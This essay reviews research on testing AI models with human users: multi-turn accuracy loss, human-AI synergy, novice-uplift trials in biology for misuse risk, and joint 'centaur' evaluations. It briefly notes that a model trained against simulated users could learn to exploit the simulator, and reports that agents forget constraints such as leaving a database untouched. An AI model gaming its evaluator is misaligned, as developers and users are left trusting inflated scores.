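All 15 models did worse on the split tasks, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so splitting the tasks had lost very little information.

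Each model attempted each task ten times, which allowed Laban and Hayashi to separate ability from luck. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and the 10th:

A = P₉₀, U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Aptitude fell by 16% in the split version, while unreliability rose by 112%. The same model scored about 50 points lower on the same task in a bad conversation than in a good one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue from such results in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of ability, which fits the single-message result. But a user who has only one conversation can still get a bad result, and a test that reports the best of several attempts would hide most of the problem.

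Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on their own wrong answers. Extra reasoning didn't help. The two reasoning models in the experiment wrote replies about a third longer than the others did, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Repeating the facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in split conversations, 65.3% when the user restated everything so far at each turn, and 76.6% when the user restated it all once at the end. It scored 90.9% when it got the whole list in one fresh message. This supports the researchers' advice to ask the model for a summary of the requirements when a conversation goes wrong, and to start a new chat with that summary. For this to work, the user has to notice that the conversation has gone wrong, and the summary has to be complete.

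Newer models still have the problem. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss in accuracy fell only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, tested five models on the same kinds of task. The split version lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 percentage points, Grok 4.5 by 16.4 points and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by 19.3 points. These drops can't be compared directly with the 39% and 33%, which are shares of the original score. Averaging GPT-4o's six task scores from the original experiment in the same way gives a drop of about 28 points, compared with 19 here, so the set-up evidently affects the size of the drop. Under the same set-up, Luna's drop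 was less than 6 points smaller than GPT-4o's.

Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own earlier replies lower its score. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the last message again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, which recovers only about a seventh of the average drop. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations succeeded after the change, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these reversals were due to chance, because repeating a run didn't always give the same result. Still, the results suggest that early wrong answers explain some individual failures but not most of the overall loss.

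These results all come from simulated users. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse, because real people change their minds and may never supply every fact. That is plausible, but real people can also object to a silly answer, which the simulated user wasn't meant to do. This may partly explain why the chat users in Anthropic's data did so well on long tasks.

### Who should ask the questions?

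Doctors ask about details that a patient may not volunteer, such as whether a headache came on within seconds. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 language models with human clinicians in simulated psychiatric consultations. The human experts scored 4.25 for professionalism in interviewing, while the best model scored 3.72. The best models scored higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). On objective measures of clinical competence, however, the experts were 37 points ahead of the strongest specialised medical model.

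A benchmark question that contains every relevant fact can't show whether a model is bad at asking for information, because there is nothing left to ask. Much professional work depends on asking for missing facts. An accountant's client may not know that a foreign bank account matters, so he won't mention it unless the accountant asks.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on questions that real patients asked over several turns. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next one, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are weaker evidence than the split-task results, since a patient's second question may be harder than the first. They still suggest that a medical score based on opening questions overstates how well a model answers later ones.

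### When to trust the model

In the Oxford trial, many people failed even though the model had mentioned a right answer. Researchers began studying this kind of failure well before chatbots were common.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To combine accuracy, error and quality scores, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

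g = (average with both − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

Compared with people alone, the combination did better, with a g of 0.64. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, it did worse:

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
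| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination of person and model at about the 41st percentile of results from whichever of the two does better alone. This is a small loss on average, but results varied widely between experiments.

In one experiment, people with an AI's advice did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The interface was the same for both tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice.

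A rough calculation shows what went wrong with the hotel reviews. Suppose that people and the AI make errors independently, and that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees. Both are then right on 40% of reviews, and exactly one of them is right on 48%. To reach 69% overall, people must have sided with whichever was right in

(69 − 40) / 48 ≈ 60%

of those disagreements. Siding with the AI every time would have been right in 69% of them. On the birds, the same calculation gives 86%. Vaccaro and colleagues offer much the same explanation: people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Those who most need the AI's help are the worst placed to judge it.

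People sometimes accept bad suggestions without checking them and sometimes dismiss good ones. Many designers have tried to fix this by showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference across these experiments.

The negative average may be slightly exaggerated. When a person and an AI system are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a particular experiment was probably a little lucky, and the combination is compared with that lucky score. A bigger limitation is that about 85% of the results came from choosing between given options, where the AI typically gave a verdict and the person made the final decision. Only 34 came from creative tasks such as writing, which are closer to what people now do with chatbots. The estimate for those tasks is positive but uncertain.

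How people use the model matters for writing too. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for more tests of joint work, describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which novices produced better work, closer to that of experts, when they wrote the text themselves and asked a model for feedback. Experts did worse when the model wrote the text, because its draft anchored their thinking. The paper also cites work by Bansal showing that an AI system that is more accurate on its own can make the team perform worse if people find it harder to predict when it will be wrong. An upgrade that raises a model's benchmark score could therefore make its users' results worse.

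### Novices who would have done better to copy

Later studies let people converse freely with modern models for hours. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on computer-based questions from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet.

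After statistical adjustment, using the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy with the models was actually a little under 3.5 times as high. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken without AI, novices with models did better than the experts.

Yet the models often did better still without the novices:

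| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the first two tests, uplift was probably large and synergy was clearly negative. Humanity's Last Exam appears to be an exception, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But this result is weak evidence of synergy, because a few participants found questions from that test published in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

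Beating the best model is also a demanding standard, because a novice choosing among five models doesn't know in advance which will score highest. Some of the gap therefore comes from picking a weaker model rather than from mishandling its answers.

About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models produced, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who overrules a model on a subject she doesn't understand will replace right answers with wrong ones fairly often, even though checking is normally good advice. When participants reported complete confidence in their own answers, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

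In principle, these novices could have matched a model's solo score by submitting its answer unchanged. A more trusting user, or one who knew which model to pick, would have got closer to that score, so assessments of misuse risk should not treat the novices' 17% as a ceiling. The Oxford participants could not have done the same without first giving the model all the facts.

Some of the biology novices also had experience testing language models, so other beginners might do worse. All eight sets of questions were on a screen and required only a good answer.

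### Eight weeks in a laboratory

When a task has to be done by hand, a person still has to carry out the model's answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on five tasks without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

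The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. No model could have done the physical work alone, so the trial measures uplift, not synergy. The companies' models had scored well on biology benchmarks, in some cases better than experts, but people with models did not complete the sequence more often than people without them.

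The trial had only nine successes in total, so it can't rule out a useful effect. One more success in the group with models would have made the two groups equal. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial with so few successes would have detected the difference only 36% of the time.

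The other results slightly favour the models. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. People with models also got further, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices complete a task unaided, this estimate implies that 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They put the probability that AI helps at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

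The small effect may have several causes. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image, although much of the work depended on what they could see. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique teaches things that text can't. People who used the models more did not succeed more often on the task where the researchers could check this. On another task, the models often gave wrong answers, so the way participants used them wasn't the only problem.

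Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without access became more convinced that they would have helped. In METR's first trial, by contrast, the people using AI overestimated how much it helped.

The trial tested mid-2025 models and beginners with four hours of training, so it is weak evidence about skilled users or current models. Repeating it with newer models would be worthwhile, but the same design would probably give another unclear answer. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% by the usual statistical standards. Alternatively, they could use easier tasks that more beginners can finish.

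## Can a test score the person and the model together?

The laboratory trial took 153 people and eight weeks, and its results were still unclear. By contrast, developers can publish a model's scores for working alone on the day they release it. Some researchers still want tests of people working with models to become a normal part of AI evaluation.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call these tests "centaur evaluations", after the creature that is half human and half horse. A person and a model solve a task together, and the score is for their joint result. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, the designers have to settle who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. They summarise the result for each model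 as

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the joint performance, K is the model's budget in tokens or computing power, and L is the person's time in minutes. The person alone achieves f(0, L), the model alone f(K, 0), and the two together f(K, L).

The formula also helps show what another minute of human attention is worth. In an invented example, a person and a model together solve 70% of tasks when the person spends 30 minutes and the model uses $10 of tokens on each task. Ten more minutes of the person's time, at $60 an hour, would raise the success rate to 76%, while $5 more of tokens would raise it to 72%. The extra time adds 0.6 percentage points per dollar and the extra tokens add 0.4, so the money is better spent on the person's time. A solo score can't show this because L is zero when the model works alone.

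Kulveit and colleagues make a similar proposal but would keep solo tests as the first of three tiers. Solo benchmarks are fast and cheap, so developers would use them to screen every model for basic ability. In the second tier, developers would use stand-ins for real users to try out ways for people and models to work together. The third tier, tests with real participants, is the slowest and most expensive. It would be for systems close to release, or for finding out how well people and models work together in a new field.

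### Better measurement or better jobs?

Both papers make a claim about measurement and a claim about where AI development is heading, and the evidence for the measurement claim is much stronger. The Oxford medical trial and Anthropic's chat data suggest that a model's score when tested alone can be far above or far below what people achieve with it.

In the laboratory trial, models with high scores on biology benchmarks gave novices no clear advantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that testing a model alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse.

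The other claim is that solo tests steer developers towards replacing workers. If researchers give models credit for matching people on tasks, developers will make them better at doing those tasks instead of at helping people do them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will displace workers and push down wages, whereas technology that complements people's skills tends to raise productivity and can raise pay.

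The first step of this argument is plausible, because developers train models on tasks that resemble popular tests. The step from benchmarks to jobs is more doubtful, because employers also respond to wages, prices and what customers will accept. Kulveit and colleagues note that in economic models the direction of technology usually depends on such prices or on policy, and seldom on leaderboards.

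It also isn't obvious that joint scores would favour models that complement people. Consider two invented models, each used by someone who would finish 70 of 100 tasks alone:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60 | 92 |
| Person and model together | 90 | 95 |
| Uplift over the person alone | 20 | 25 |
| Synergy over the better of the two | 20 | 3 |

B ranks first by joint result or uplift, but it is also the better replacement for the person. Ranking by synergy would put A first, although users would get more done with B. Developers could also raise B's synergy score by making B worse at working alone, as long as it still did well with a person.

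Kulveit and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also proposing measures such as what users learn, whether they trust the model to the right degree and how much control they feel they have. A model that did everything itself would probably do badly on some of these. But someone would have to decide how much each measure counts, and a company that mainly wants cheap output may ignore all of them.

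### The same tasks for three groups

To measure uplift and synergy properly, researchers need results for the person alone, the model alone and both together on the same tasks. They would randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same time, and have graders mark all the work without knowing who produced it. The model's solo results cost relatively little because it can attempt every task many times.

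Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real issues from open-source software. They would add a fourth group, in which the person and the model work at different times, such as when someone leaves an agent to work and edits the result later. Besides the number of issues resolved, researchers would record the time taken, whether reviewers accepted the code, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the model. Participants would also solve other problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether working with the model had made them more or less skilled.

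The number of people is the main obstacle. Suppose 60% of people succeed alone and 70% succeed with the model, and each person attempts one task. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. That gives about 356 people per group, or 712 altogether. If each task takes two hours and pays $50 an hour, the participants cost about $71,000. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,470 people per group. Comparing ten models with one another would require at least 3,560 people, while ten solo tests can run overnight.

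Researchers can recruit fewer people by giving each of them several tasks. Results from the same person tend to be alike, so ten tasks from one person tell them less than one task from each of ten people. With m tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's results, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If m is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 676 attempts, which 68 people could provide. The researchers also need enough different tasks, because results from a thousand people on the same five tasks would be weak evidence of performance on a sixth.

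### What the first joint tests found

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. It tested 45 skilled programmers with and without AI, along with five language models. The tasks included vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code meant to defeat models, and enough tedious work to slow down a person without AI.

Models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. The synergy is about 12 percentage points, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found a negative average in older experiments. But Luo and colleagues chose the tasks to produce this pattern. They kept a task template only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions and each leading model solved at most one of 10. The results show that synergy is possible on such tasks, but not how common such tasks are at work. Newer models may also solve many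 of them alone, and the synergy would then shrink even if people with AI did better than before.

In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in three harnesses on 101 command-line tasks, without human participants. In one version of each task, the agent gets complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user gives the instructions in pieces, changes requirements, and sometimes asks for something unsafe to test the agent's response.

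In Claude Code, one of the harnesses, the average pass rate was 47.4% with complete instructions and 46.8% with the simulated user. Individual results changed much more than the average. With the simulated user, 17.9% of runs went from failure to success and 18.5% went from success to failure. The overall drop was much smaller than in Laban and Hayashi's experiments, where splitting the instructions lowered accuracy by a third or more. This may be partly because agents in REALCLI can check their work against real files and had ten hours with the simulated user, compared with six hours without.

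The simulated user mostly supplied information that the solo agent already had, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert user would add. The agents passed 98.8% of the checks on following a series of changed requirements, but only 54.4% of those on remembering earlier constraints and 29.3% of those on handling contradictory instructions. A programmer who tells the agent at the start not to touch the customer database may therefore need to repeat the instruction later.

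Liu and colleagues also combine task success R with a score for collaboration, S:

J = R × S

Claude Opus 5 got the highest J in the Terminus-2 harness, with 62.4% for task success and 60.2% for collaboration, which gives 37.6%. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 49.5% of tasks but scored only 17.1% for collaboration, so its J was 8.5%. (Here J is a product of two scores, not the joint result of a person and a model.)

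These collaboration scores are hard to interpret because the marking is strict. A model gets credit for a type of behaviour only if it meets every requirement in at least 75% of the tasks that test that behaviour, so an improvement from 74% to 76% raises its score for that behaviour from zero to one. Liu and colleagues also report that 91% of successful runs with the user failed at least one collaboration check, but agents that usually behave well could produce this result. Each task has about 16 checklist items, and an agent that passed each one 86% of the time would fail at least one in about 91% of runs if its failures were independent.

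In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) studied professionals working on problems from their own work. Fifty people from 40 occupations recorded about 115 hours of screen activity, mostly while working with Claude. Each problem needed at least an hour and five connected steps. The recordings also show what people did with answers outside the chat window. For example, an architect took Claude's floor plan into a design program and rebuilt part of it.

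Two annotators labelled 692 uses of AI output. The professionals used 65.9% of the outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. They rated the collaboration 4 or 5 out of 5 in almost 85% of sessions. Nobody did the same work without AI, so these figures don't measure how much it helped. METR's first trial showed that people can be satisfied with help that slows them down.

| Test | Person alone | Model alone | Both together |
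|---|---|---|---|
| CentaurEval | 18.89% | 0.67% | 31.11% |
| REALCLI, in Claude Code | not tested | 47.4% | 46.8%, with a simulated user |
| KOLAB | not tested | not tested | ratings and use of outputs |

An earlier system, Collaborative Gym, works with either real or simulated users but, as Hayati and colleagues point out, covers only three predefined tasks.

### Can a model stand in for the user?

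A simulated user never gets tired and costs much less than a professional, so researchers can run the same conversation with every new model. In REALCLI, a language model receives a script with about 16 pieces of information to hold back and six situations to create. It brings in each one at a point that depends on what the agent has done. Other researchers give a model a role and let it improvise, or train it on records of real conversations.

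It is much easier to check whether a simulated user follows its instructions than whether it behaves like a person. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play someone who knows the answer to a mystery and gives short replies to an agent's questions. People audited 100 randomly chosen games and found that every reply had followed the rules. That is enough for a guessing game with strict rules, but a model can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave very differently from a real client.

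Checks against real behaviour have gone worse. The Oxford trial's simulated patients poorly predicted how its real participants would behave. Hayati and colleagues asked models to predict whether a professional would use, modify or reject an AI's output. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on F1, which combines how often a model's predictions are right with how many of the actual cases it finds. The models also estimated how satisfied people were. GPT-6's estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with the real ratings and Gemini's 0.08, and both models tended to predict high ratings. Showing them more of the earlier work didn't reliably improve their predictions. A simulated user built on such a model would probably accept results that a real client would send back.

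A simulated partner can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 models on small mazes. Most could solve a maze alone, even when given two copies that each hid about half of the squares. When two instances of the same model each got one copy and had to agree on a route, nearly all did worse. In one case, one instance of Grok 3 gave coordinates with the row first, and the other read them with the column first. A person might have noticed the mix-up and asked about it. A tester couldn't tell from the final score alone which instance caused the failure.

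Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably show too little of people's fatigue, emotions and biases, and want to use them only for early screening. That seems right, but even screening requires some evidence that simulated users rank models in the same order as real users do. Researchers could get this evidence by testing a few models with both kinds of users and repeating the comparison as models change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says no widely trusted simulator exists yet. Training a model to score well with simulated users before such checks would be risky, because the model could learn to exploit patterns in the simulator's behavior.

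### Objections to joint tests

Kulveit and colleagues propose shared testing platforms and crowdsourced participants to address the objection about cost. They cite companies that recruit patients for clinical trials and LMArena, a public ranking that relies on volunteers to compare chatbots' answers. But LMArena's volunteers need only a moment to choose the better of two answers, and crowdsourcing two hours of a tax lawyer's time is much harder. Joint tests will probably remain rare for expert work unless developers or governments pay for them.

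Results are also noisy because people vary a lot. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Riedl and Weidmann, analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. The most able people did best overall, but less able people gained most from the model. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI but not when working alone. Two groups with the same professional skill could therefore get quite different joint results. Having each person work both with and without the model removes much of this noise. Researchers should also measure how good participants are at using AI, so that others can judge whether the results apply to their own staff.

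If participants get better during the study, the results depend on whether they work alone or with the model first. If everyone works alone first and practice adds 5 points to their success rate in the second half, those 5 points will be counted as uplift from the model. Researchers can prevent this by having a random half of the participants start with the model. But people may learn a method from the model and use it later when they work alone, which would make the uplift look too small. Having separate groups work with and without the model avoids that problem but requires more participants. And no design works well if people refuse to do their share of tasks without AI, as some did in METR's second trial.

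Developers may replace a model before researchers publish their results. If the tasks stay secret, researchers can reuse the results of people who worked alone when they test the next model. They then need to recruit only a group to work with the new model and a few people to work alone, to check that the old results still hold. Companies can also randomly assign different models to users of an existing product, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests. This quickly shows which model helps users more, but not how well they would do without one. Some findings about people, such as whether users leave out important facts, may still hold for later models.

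Working out the model's share of a joint result is also hard. In the earlier example, the person alone completes 70 tasks, the model alone completes 60, and the two together complete 90. The model therefore adds 20 tasks if the person is counted first and 60 if the model is counted first. Averaging the two, a method called the Shapley value, credits the model with 40 tasks and the person with 50. These shares add up to 90, but dividing the credit this way is only a convention. If the person will be working there either way, an employer deciding whether to buy the model needs to know that it would add 20 tasks.

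Researchers can compare two models without dividing the credit between person and model. If they randomly assign similar people to one model or the other, any systematic difference in the joint results comes from the models and how people use them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes a similar trial, which randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of computing power. It attributes about 56% of the total reduction in working time to greater computing power. The other 44% is a remainder that includes better model design and software, and users' own learning. To separate the models' progress from the users', researchers could randomly assign people to an old or a new model in the same month.
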